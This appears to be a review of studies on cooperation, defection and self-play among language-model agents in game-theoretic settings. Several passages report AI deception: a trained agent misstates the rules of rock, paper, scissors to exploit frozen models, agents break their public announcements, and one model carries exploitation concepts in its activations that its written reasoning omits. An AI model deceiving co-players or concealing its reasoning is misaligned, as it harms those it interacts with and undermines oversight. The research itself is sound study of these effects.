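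Trust-and-Split has only ten coins, but the players have to communicate. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players each send one message before making their proposals. Both hands become public afterwards, so a player can see whether the other lied and respond in the next round. If both are honest and the winner takes all the coins, the winner earns 100 points and the loser nothing. Each player can expect to win half the time, so this averages 50 each. If both always demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

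If players are either fully cooperative or fully greedy, each game's rules determine its versions of the payoffs T, R, P and S. The last column shows how much reciprocity is needed for cooperation to give a higher payoff than defection, ignoring discounting.

| Game | T | R | P | S | a − b needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.67 |
| Split No-Comm | 141.7 | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 0.24 |
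| Trust-and-Split | 52.5 | 50 | 27.5 | 25 | 0.10 |

All the models ended up near the greedy payoff in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model began above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the two division games, the Qwen models first improved beyond the greedy level and then collapsed back to it. Llama and Gemma started those games with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play, so they were learning to play for the first time rather than losing earlier cooperation.

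In Split No-Comm, greedy play meant asking for as many of each item as possible, including items worth more to the other player. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands truthfully and then each claimed all the coins. Training didn't discourage this honesty, because lying about a hand gains nothing when both players demand everything regardless of the messages.

The Trust-and-Split result is the most striking because defection gains so little there. Defecting on a cooperator brings only 2.5 extra points a round, while mutual defection leaves each player 22.5 points worse off than mutual cooperation. Cooperation would earn more if a co-player were just 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Either the models reacted even less than this to earlier rounds, or their reactions were too weak for training to pick up. Training could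 miss them because the gain from demanding more coins is immediate, while the retaliation comes a round later and its effect is mixed with that of everything else in the rest of the game. The demands can also grow gradually. When a player with the losing hand asks for one coin, it gains about 0.9 points and the other player loses about 9, and the other player may well not retaliate. Measuring a − b in the models before and during training would help to separate these explanations.

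Piche and colleagues also ran naive training with earlier versions of the agent mixed in among its co-players. Average payoffs still ended at 1.0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 83.5 in Split No-Comm and 29.0 in Trust-and-Split, all close to the greedy level. These runs differed from the researchers' method, Advantage Alignment, only in leaving out the term that takes the co-player's learning into account. Most runs with that term learned to cooperate, so cooperation was possible with these models and games.

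This is good evidence that naive training can override a small model's cooperative habits, since it happened across three model families and three quite different games. It is less clear how far the result extends. The largest model that Piche and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters, and a much larger model might reciprocate strongly enough from the start to stay cooperative. Ten rounds leave little time for cooperation to recover after a defection, and with only two players, each always knows whom to punish. The Split No-Comm prompt also instructed the model to maximize its own total points, so the instruction and the reward encouraged the same behavior. A model instructed to treat the other player fairly might resist for longer, though a reward based only on its own payoff would still favor ignoring those instructions.

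### Learning to exploit a fixed model

When both agents learn, they end up defecting against each other. If only one learns, it can keep the higher payoff for itself because the other never adjusts. This happened when Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B in the game Trust-and-Split against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort.

The smaller model did badly at first but began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after roughly 50 training steps. It did this partly by demanding more coins and, in some conversations, by misstating the rules of rock, paper, scissors. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the example that Piche and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was about arithmetic and did not address whether the other player might be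 deceiving it.

A player with the losing hand gains only 5 points by lying. If both players demand all ten coins, it gets five, worth 5 points. If its lie persuades the co-player to ask for none, it gets all ten, worth 10 points, and the co-player loses 50 points. Nobody rewarded the model for deceiving anyone, but its score included the 5 points it gained and did not include the 50 its co-player lost.

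Three training runs against GPT-OSS-120B support this result. Piche and colleagues also trained an agent against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, again at low reasoning effort. After about 150 steps, the agent began to exploit GPT-5 nano with the same kind of false claim. Cost and limited access restricted this experiment to a single run, so it shows that such exploitation is possible but gives little evidence of how reliably it happens. Neither experiment tested the frozen models at higher reasoning effort, which might have exposed such a crude lie. Still, an operator can't assume that a model is safe from exploitation just because it is larger than the agents it meets.

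### Selection by users

Payoffs can also shape a population of agents without further training if people copy the assistants that seem to do best. Willis, Zhao and colleagues simulated this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They prompted each model to write strategies for three games with either a selfish or a collective attitude. The model first described each strategy in words, then turned it into a program. This produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

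The games lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, the pot doubled. In the collective risk game, everyone received 2 points if at least half the group contributed, and anyone who did not contribute kept 1 point. In the common pool game, players harvested a shared stock that regrew only if enough of them held back. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

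The simulated population had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, a user's assistant played four games, and the user then compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen other user. The chance of copying that user's model and attitude was 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the other user's payoff minus its own, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. This pressure is quite gentle, since a user copies an equally successful peer 50 per cent of the time and one that is ahead by 0.1 only 52.5 per cent of the time. Willis and colleagues ran each simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes. Welfare in the table runs from 0 for the lowest possible total payoff to 100 per cent for the highest.

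| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, selfish prompts took over in all three games and welfare was poor. Payoffs partly explain why group size matters. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 point returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective users by chance. If half of all users are collective, this happens in about 1 in 16 groups of four but almost never in groups of 64. The high payoffs in these groups encourage other users to copy their members.

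Reciprocity is also much weaker in a large anonymous group. Players can react only to the total number of cooperators, and one player's choice changes that number by one out of 63. So a − b is close to zero for each player, even if all the others respond to cooperation.

The attitude in the prompt does not fully determine how an assistant plays. In the common pool game with groups of four, stronger selection reduced the share of collective users to 12 per cent, but welfare rose to 94 per cent. Gemini's selfish strategies had taken over, and they managed the stock well in small groups. In groups of 64, selfish prompts stayed in the majority, with collective users making up 23 to 36 per cent of the population under weaker selection, depending on the game, and 3 to 6 per cent under stronger selection. Having each assistant play 16 games per generation instead of four made little difference.

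Willis and colleagues present these results as a sign of where such pressure leads, not a prediction of how quickly any real market would get there. Their simulated users care only about payoffs and can switch assistants freely, while real users may be loyal to a brand or find switching a nuisance. The strategies were also fixed programs, so an assistant could react to events within a game only in ways the model had already written into its program.

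## What agents learn by playing against copies of themselves

In self-play, an agent trains by playing against current or earlier copies of itself. Piche and colleagues used self-play to train the language models that ended up in mutual defection. This result is puzzling because self-play also produced the strongest programs for Go, chess and two-player poker, and because an agent that only meets copies of itself would earn more if their shared policy cooperated.

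### The guarantee in zero-sum games

Go, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in such a game, each player's policy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent, including opponents unlike any it met in training. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone, so a new opponent cannot score more than the old one did. Because the payoffs sum to zero, the player who keeps the equilibrium policy cannot score less than before. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, choosing each hand with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent.

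This argument fails when both players can gain or lose together, because a stranger can then lower both payoffs. For example, two tit-for-tat players who value the future enough are in equilibrium, but if an unconditional defector replaces one of them, both sides earn less. This is possible because an equilibrium only rules out changes that benefit the player who makes them. Always defecting does guarantee a payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only of at least 1 per round.

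Even in zero-sum games, the guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium, and training may stop well short of one. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA to play the board game Diplomacy without using any human games. In a two-player version, DORA scored 78 per cent on average over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck. Yet a new agent trained specifically to beat a frozen copy of DORA won 90.5 per cent of the time.

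### Zero-sum self-play with language models

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to improve language models' general reasoning. A single model played both sides of three games: tic-tac-toe, a very small form of poker and a zero-sum negotiation game. It received a reward only at the end of each game. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent across eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning, none of which it had trained on.

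Part of the benefit came from an opponent that improved along with the model. Throughout training, the model won only 51 to 52 per cent of its games against a copy from 16 steps earlier, so the games stayed challenging. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to 62.5 per cent of them, but its reasoning improved less.

Liu and colleagues did not measure cooperation and name cooperative games as future work. The closest follow-up, *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), used SPIRAL as a baseline and added Hanabi, a card game in which the players share one score. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe also improved at a small version of Hanabi, so competitive practice can make a model a more skilful partner. But no player can gain at a partner's expense in Hanabi, so this result is weak evidence of how a model responds to the temptation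 to defect. There seems to be no published study of how zero-sum self-play changes a model's behavior in a social dilemma.

Such a study would be worth doing, because a habit that is correct in zero-sum games would be harmful elsewhere, and nobody knows whether models carry it over. A model that had learned to treat the co-player's gain as its own loss would act to increase the difference between its payoff and the co-player's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting improves that difference by 5 points whatever the co-player does, but improves the model's own payoff by only 1 or 2.

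### Why one shared policy does not learn to cooperate

Suppose one policy plays both sides of a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates with probability p. An agent's expected payoff is 1 − p + 4q − pq, where q is the co-player's probability of cooperating. The co-player is a copy, so q equals p and the payoff becomes

1 + 3p − p².

The slope of this curve is 3 − 2p, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1. If training followed that slope, the policy would end up always cooperating. But the usual policy gradient update follows only −(1 + p), which is always negative.

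The two slopes differ because raising p has two effects. The agent cooperates more, which lowers its payoff at a rate of 1 + p. Its copy also cooperates more, which raises the agent's payoff at a rate of 4 − p, but the usual update leaves out this second effect.

| p | Payoff to each | Usual update | Omitted term | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.29 | −1.1 | +3.9 | +2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | −1.5 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
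| 0.9 | 2.89 | −1.9 | +3.1 | +1.2 |

If two copies of an agent each cooperate with probability p = 0.9, then in a batch of 100 games both cooperate in about 81, only one defects in about 18, and both defect in about 1. Of the 200 moves, the 180 cooperative ones earn 2.7 points on average, because 162 earn 3 and 18 earn nothing. The 20 defections earn 4.6 on average, because 18 earn 5 and 2 earn 1. Defection therefore earns 1.9 points more on average, so training makes it more likely.

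After the update, the shared policy cooperates a little less and both copies earn less in the next batch. This loss does not correct the mistake, because the advantage compares each move with the policy's current average, which has also fallen. Defections therefore still score above cooperative moves within the new batch.

The copies share their parameters, but each draws its own move at random. Within any one game, one copy's cooperation does not make the other more likely to cooperate, so the data contain no evidence that the two policies change together. If the copies also shared the random draw, they would always make the same move. Cooperation would then earn 3 and defection 1, and the usual update would train them to cooperate.

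Leaving the term out can be justified. In SPIRAL, the update weights each side's moves by that side's own result. If it weighted every move by both sides' results, the results would cancel in a zero-sum game and the model would learn nothing. The usual update also gives the right answer for an agent that will later meet players whose policies do not change with its own, but the wrong one for an agent that will only meet copies of itself.

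### Training on the sum of both payoffs

The simplest way to restore the missing term is to reward each agent with the sum of both payoffs. The co-player's gain of 4 − q then counts alongside the agent's own loss of 1 + q, so the slope becomes 3 − 2q. This equals the full slope above when the two policies are the same. In the batch of 100 games, a cooperative move now scores 5.9 on average and a defection 4.7.

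A partial weight on the co-player's payoff can also be enough. If the reward is the agent's own payoff plus λ times the co-player's, the slope between copies is −(1 + p) + λ(4 − p). It stays positive all the way to full cooperation only if λ is at least 2/3. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) compared weights of 0, 1 and −1 in a negotiation game, using GPT-3.5, already an old model by then. Two players exchanged messages about how to divide a few books, hats and balls, and both received nothing unless their final proposals matched. In each iteration, the model played 500 games against itself and then trained on the dialogues with above-average scores.

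With a weight of 1, the average score rose from 0.7 to 12.1, out of a possible average of 15. With a weight of 0, so that each player counted only its own points, it still rose from 0.4 to 5.8 out of 7.5. These gains are consistent with the results in social dilemmas because greed is not a dominant strategy in this game. A player that demands everything usually gets no deal and so no points. Most of the improvement also came from learning the rules, since the model reached agreement in 6.8 per cent of games before training and over 90 per cent afterwards.

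Piche and colleagues trained agents on summed rewards in Trust-and-Split, their coin-dividing game with messages, where agents have more to gain from greed. They then paired the resulting cooperators with agents trained only on their own payoff. The table gives the row agent's average points per round.

| | Against a summed-reward agent | Against an own-payoff agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Summed-reward agent** | 49.9 | 17.5 |
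| **Own-payoff agent** | 50.6 | 27.5 |

When playing each other, the cooperators scored close to the maximum average of 50. Against defectors, they earned 17.5 points while the defectors earned 50.6. Each player holds the winning hand half the time, so a score of 17.5 means the cooperators got at most 3.5 of the ten coins on average even when the coins were worth more to them.

More experience with defectors might not have fixed this. In the single-round game, cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises the defector's by 4, so an agent rewarded for the sum of both scores should keep cooperating. The same holds in Trust-and-Split, where a cooperator and a defector together earned 68.1 points and two defectors only 55. Retaliation lowers the sum in the current round, so it raises the agent's total reward only if it makes the co-player more cooperative later.

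The four numbers in the table also form a Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer choosing which of these two agents to deploy would earn more with the own-payoff agent, whatever other developers chose. Training on summed rewards therefore solves the problem for a developer who controls both players, but it leaves an agent open to exploitation by other developers' agents.

### Learners that do reach cooperation

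Agents trained in self-play to maximize their own payoff do not always learn to defect. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) that a Q-learner playing against itself can move from always defecting to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

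A Q-learner mostly picks the move with the higher estimated long-run value. Here, the estimates depend on the outcome of the previous round. Both copies use the same table of estimates, which starts out favoring defection everywhere. The learner reaches Pavlov in two steps:

1. Both copies defect repeatedly, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true, low value. The estimate for cooperating there started higher than that value and nobody has tested it. Once the estimate for defecting drops below it, both copies switch to cooperation in the same round.
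2. The copies now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because they still defect after cooperating together. The estimate for that defection falls until cooperating looks better there too, and from then on they cooperate in every round.

The copies usually switch actions together because they share one table and rarely choose at random. The table therefore seldom records the payoff of 0 for cooperating alone. Unlike the policy gradient learner, the Q-learner usually switches to cooperation at the same time as its co-player.

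The proof requires the learner to remember the previous round, start with suitably optimistic estimates, learn in small steps and rarely explore, which means choosing the move with the lower estimate. If the learner explores at all, the theorem guarantees only a high probability of reaching Pavlov or the alternating strategy. In simulations with an exploration rate of 20 per cent, no run reached cooperation.

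Finally, the theorem requires a discount factor greater than (T − R)/(R − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 1, so the theorem does not apply. The threshold is this high because Pavlov punishes for only one round. A player who defects gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, after which both players cooperate again, so defecting is better whenever the future counts for less than the present. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 1/3.

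Bertrand and colleagues found the same progression in a small neural network. They first trained it against a random player, which taught it to always defect, and then against itself while gradually reducing exploration. It reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. They also cite simulations in which two separate Q-learners cooperated most of the time, so cooperation may not require a shared table, although the proof depends on one.

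The title refers to collusion because the researchers had pricing algorithms in mind. Two sellers that learn to keep prices high cooperate with each other at their customers' expense.

### Conventions that fail with outsiders

A policy that cooperates well with its copy may still do badly against other policies. Against an unconditional defector, Pavlov alternates between cooperating and defecting and earns an average of 0.5 a round, while the defector earns 3. Self-play didn't train it to do better because its copy never defected unconditionally.

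Bakhtin and colleagues found a similar weakness in the full version of Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. In the version they studied, players give orders at the same time and cannot send messages, and an attack often succeeds only if another player's unit supports exactly that attack. The total score is fixed, but two players can gain together at the expense of the other five, so the two-player guarantee does not apply.

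The researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as the rest would score a seventh of the total, or about 14.3 per cent.

| One agent | Six co-players | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |

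The outsider did badly in both directions, so a difference in strength between DORA and SearchBot cannot alone explain the results. The last two rows are stronger evidence, because those agents had the same design and training method and differed only in the random choices made during training. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run probably settled on its own conventions about whom to support and where to attack. A later paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), also describes DORA as playing poorly with agents other than itself, and introduces a method that keeps self-play close to human play.

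The negotiation results show a milder version of this problem. After training on summed rewards, GPT-3.5 reached an efficient division, in which neither player could get more without the other getting less, in 89.6 per cent of games with its copy but only 38 per cent of games with people. Liao and colleagues attribute some of the failed agreements to human error, so private conventions explain at most part of the gap.

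### Reasoning about a copy

When an agent trains against a copy of itself, the usual update treats the copy's moves as given. But a language model choosing its move can reason that a similar model will probably make the same choice, so if it cooperates, mutual cooperation is likely.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theorists think it is, because a player's choice is evidence of what a similar player will do. Causal decision theorists think the player should still defect, because the choice does not affect what the co-player does and defecting earns more either way.

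Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how language models handle the question. They gave nine models a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma along with a score, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar the co-player was. Without any score, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With one, they behaved as follows:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent.
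- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, usually reasoning that it had no control over the other player.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, in 70 per cent of trials, at a score of 80 per cent. Above that, its cooperation fell back to zero.
- GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

Each setting had only ten trials, but the change from never cooperating to always cooperating is too large to be chance. The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest, because they treated maximising their own payoff as an important consideration at every score and hardly mentioned the welfare of both players.

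Several models treat the score s as the probability that the co-player would make the same move. Their answer then depends on the move they assume for a co-player that does not match. If it defects whatever the agent does, cooperating earns 3s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/3. If it makes the opposite move, defecting earns 5 − 4s on average, and cooperating is better only when s is above 5/7.

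Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium concept for such players. A player considering a change of policy assumes that the co-player will make the same change with probability w and otherwise keep its current policy. The slope becomes −(1 + p) + w(4 − p), where w weights the term that the usual update leaves out. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when w is above 1/2. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/3, the same as the weight needed on a co-player's payoff and the reciprocity needed near full cooperation in the repeated game. All three make up for the payoff an agent loses by cooperating, because they link its choice to what the co-player does or earns.

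Players can also use similarity in a way that causal decision theory accepts. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues have each player submit a policy, for example as a program. The policy receives a number that measures how much the two submitted policies differ, and returns a move. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates only if the difference is very small. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the number changes, so the other program defects and the player who switched earns 1 instead of 3. Each player's choice of policy therefore affects the co-player's move, and cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

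That solution depends on a score that nobody can fake, but Kundu and colleagues found that the source of the score made little difference to how language models behaved. They told five models that it came from one of ten tests, ranging from moral dilemmas to random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated scores from dice and coins as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100 per cent.

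The models also gave high similarity scores when they judged similarity themselves. After reading another model's answers and explanations, they gave scores of at least 62 per cent, even on a hard knowledge test where their actual answers mostly differed. When the researchers instead used agreement between the actual answers on that test as the score, the models defected almost every time. With their own ratings, they recovered about 62 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. Relying on those ratings is risky, because GPT-5.4 mini defects at any score, and a model that cooperates with it because it seems similar earns nothing.

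## How well language-model agents predict co-players and allow for mistakes

A similarity score is a weak guide to a co-player's next move, but in a repeated game the agent can also see the co-player's earlier moves, which are better evidence. The agent's best response depends on the co-player's policy. Always defecting earns the most against a co-player that ignores the agent's moves, but not against tit-for-tat when the discount factor is high enough.

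An agent has to infer the co-player's policy from its moves and then choose a good response. If players sometimes make mistakes, the agent also has to judge whether a defection was deliberate. Failure at any of these steps can lead to mutual defection, so researchers can't tell from a low cooperation rate which step went wrong.

### Predicting a move without acting on it

Akata and colleagues found GPT-4 to be unforgiving in an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0, and they told GPT-4 in the prompt that there would be ten rounds. Its co-player was a program that defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated at first and then defected until the end. The result held when they changed the wording, labels or currency, with joint cooperation at 10 per cent or less in all but two versions.

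Retaliating earned GPT-4 90 points. Forgiving would have earned it only 72, but would have raised the pair's total from 100 to 154. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which was the best response. So this result does not show a failure to predict. But GPT-4 played the same way in the last round and under different chances of the game continuing, so it probably wasn't reasoning about how many rounds were left.

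A coordination game separates prediction from action more clearly, because GPT-4 predicted its co-player's moves but did not act on its predictions. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players earn points only if they pick the same option, and each prefers a different one. Agreeing on a player's favourite gives that player 10 points and the other 7. GPT-4 picked its own favourite every time, even though it was playing with a program that alternated between the options. It averaged 5 points a round, when taking turns would have earned 8.5. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round five onward, and from round three when it saw the game as an outside observer.

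Akata and colleagues then prompted the model to predict the co-player's move and consider the likely result of each of its own moves before choosing. They call this social chain-of-thought. With this prompt, GPT-4 began taking turns in round five. The researchers also had 195 people play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, with or without the prompt. In the Battle of the Sexes, the prompt raised both coordination and people's scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly raised joint cooperation and had no detectable effect on people's scores. The smaller effect in this game makes sense, because correctly predicting a co-player's move does not by itself give a player a reason to cooperate.

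GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and in these games it answered with a single token, so it could not write out any reasoning first. Newer models still have trouble, though not always at the same step. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested several models in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. Each player picks one of two options. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents were programs with known rules, including some that form beliefs about the other player and update them every round.

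GPT-5.4 was good at using information about its opponent's beliefs but poor at inferring them. It chose the best move in 67 per cent of 54 test decisions when it had only the history, and in 96 per cent when the researchers gave it the opponent's actual beliefs. Its own estimates of those beliefs were less accurate than always answering 50 per cent.

Asking for a prediction first had mixed effects. Against the most sophisticated standard opponent, it improved GPT-5.4's result over a 50-round match by 9 points as hider and by 1.7 points as seeker, though the smaller gain could be chance. With the same request, Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, did about 27 points worse as seeker against a simple win-stay, lose-shift program. The prompt that helped GPT-4 take turns therefore does not always help.

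In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found that language models have trouble acting on information about their opponents. They trained simple statistical readouts, called probes, to recover facts about the game from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In repeated two-move games, the probes recovered an opponent's habits more accurately than the models could state them. Choosing the best response to what the probes recovered would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. When the recovered information was added to the prompt, the models' moves followed it more closely, but their payoffs did not consistently rise.

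The opponents explain at least part of this difference. Sobotka and colleagues used opponents that mixed their moves in fixed proportions, so counting past moves was nearly enough to predict them. The opponents in Xie and colleagues' study kept changing, so an agent had to track them from round to round. An agent might learn to do this by training with a varied pool of co-players. In one method from *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), the model instead names the co-player's likely strategy from a list, and a program then simulates the game against that strategy and picks the move.

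### What models write about the horizon and the opponent

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, asked models to explain every move, and the explanations give some evidence of what the models take into account. Their tournaments used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the main design, two copies each of ten standard strategies and two language models played one another. After each of five phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. The prompt included an instruction to maximise total score and the chance that the match would end after each round. Seven tournaments produced almost 32,000 moves with explanations.

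The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated.

| Chance of ending | Discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

The first two discount factors are above the thresholds for cooperating with grim (1/2) and tit-for-tat (2/3), and 0.25 is far below both. Gemini cooperated less at 0.25, but GPT-4o-mini cooperated most at that level, where cooperation was least likely to benefit it. GPT-4o-mini had no players left by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 players.

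Two language models coded a random tenth of the explanations from all seven tournaments, including two that used the older Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo. About 95 per cent of the explanations from Google's models referred to the horizon, compared with 76 per cent from OpenAI's, and Google's were more often explicit about it. The difference was larger in the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending, where the coders agreed that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 10. In one explanation, GPT-4o-mini correctly noted the 75 per cent chance but gave it too little weight, and cooperated to build trust in case the game went on.

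Both companies' models discussed the opponent in about three quarters of their explanations, but this figure is hard to interpret because one coder looked for a stated guess about the opponent's strategy and the other accepted any reaction to its past moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the written reasoning drives the decisions because the two vary together, but they would also vary together if something else in the model caused both. Each tournament was run only once, so some of the changes in population may be luck. One of the standard strategies also predicted its co-player, without using language. It estimated whether the co-player was using tit-for-tat, grim, unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection, and played the best response to the most likely one. With the newer models and a 10 per cent chance of ending, this strategy grew from 2 players to 7, while GPT-4o-mini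 reached 3 and Gemini stayed at 2.

### Looking inside a model for the co-player's strategy

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows how an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, represents its co-player as it reasons. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed strategies, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70 per cent chance of the game continuing.

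The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it which of the five strategies it was facing and which move it would make. They read its answers from the probabilities it gave to each option. The table shows how often the model identified the co-player, and the probability it gave to the best move, before it began reasoning and after it finished. The last column shows how often a player that always defects would make the best move.

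| Co-player | Identified correctly | Probability of best move | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% | 100% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% | 100% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% | 100% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% | 97% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% | 0% |

Reasoning appears to help in four of the five rows, but defecting is the right answer in nearly all of those games. Even against grim, defecting in round one triggers permanent retaliation, which makes defecting correct in the other 29 rounds. A player that always defects would therefore score higher than the model in every row except tit-for-tat. The model identified the random player only 26 per cent of the time, little better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing, but still usually played well against it. It is hard to tell from these scores whether the model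 used what it had inferred.

Tit-for-tat is the only co-player that calls for cooperation throughout, and reasoning made the model play worse against it. In 95 per cent of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong identification, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. The model's own defections made identification harder, because after a run of mutual defection tit-for-tat looks exactly like an unconditional defector, and the ten-round window excludes the earlier evidence. The probability the model gave to tit-for-tat fell from an average of 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

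An agent in this position can test the co-player by cooperating once and watching its next move. Against an unconditional defector, the agent loses 1 point. Against tit-for-tat, the test can restore cooperation, which yields about 3.6 points more than continued defection when the game has a 70 per cent chance of continuing. The test is therefore worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above roughly 22 per cent. The model's average estimate of that chance was well above this, at 43 per cent, but it combines games in which the model was nearly certain of tit-for-tat with games in which it had almost ruled it out.

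The researchers also used a method that translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. In one game against tit-for-tat, the method found words such as "exploit" 605 tokens before the model wrote anything similar. In about 74 per cent of rounds, it found words about exploitation that never appeared in the model's written reasoning. Written explanations like those that Payne and Alloui-Cros collected may therefore leave out part of what influences a move. The researchers did not alter these activations, so it isn't known whether they cause the model to defect. The study also covers only one model of moderate size, which played only against fixed co-players.

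### When co-players announce their moves

Agents can also use co-players' messages to predict their moves, but the messages may be false. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In every round, the agents wrote private plans, took turns announcing a move to the group, and then chose their actual moves. Each agent then saw everyone's moves and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The full experiment contains about 126,000 agent-rounds.

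How often a model acted against its own announcement depended heavily on the game. The rate ranged from 15 to 97 per cent for GPT-5.2, from 0 to 62 per cent for Claude, and from 10 to 99 per cent for Llama. Where the rates were highest, agents had already written the lie into their private plans more than 90 per cent of the time. The planning prompt may have encouraged this, since it asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must accept a lower payoff or everyone loses, GPT-5.2 had planned fewer than 5 per cent of its broken announcements.

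An agent can break its announcement by cooperating as well as by defecting. In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Groups of GPT-5.2 announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and earned 2.00 each. Groups of Llama broke their announcements just as often, but they announced expensive meals, ordered cheap ones and earned 2.99.

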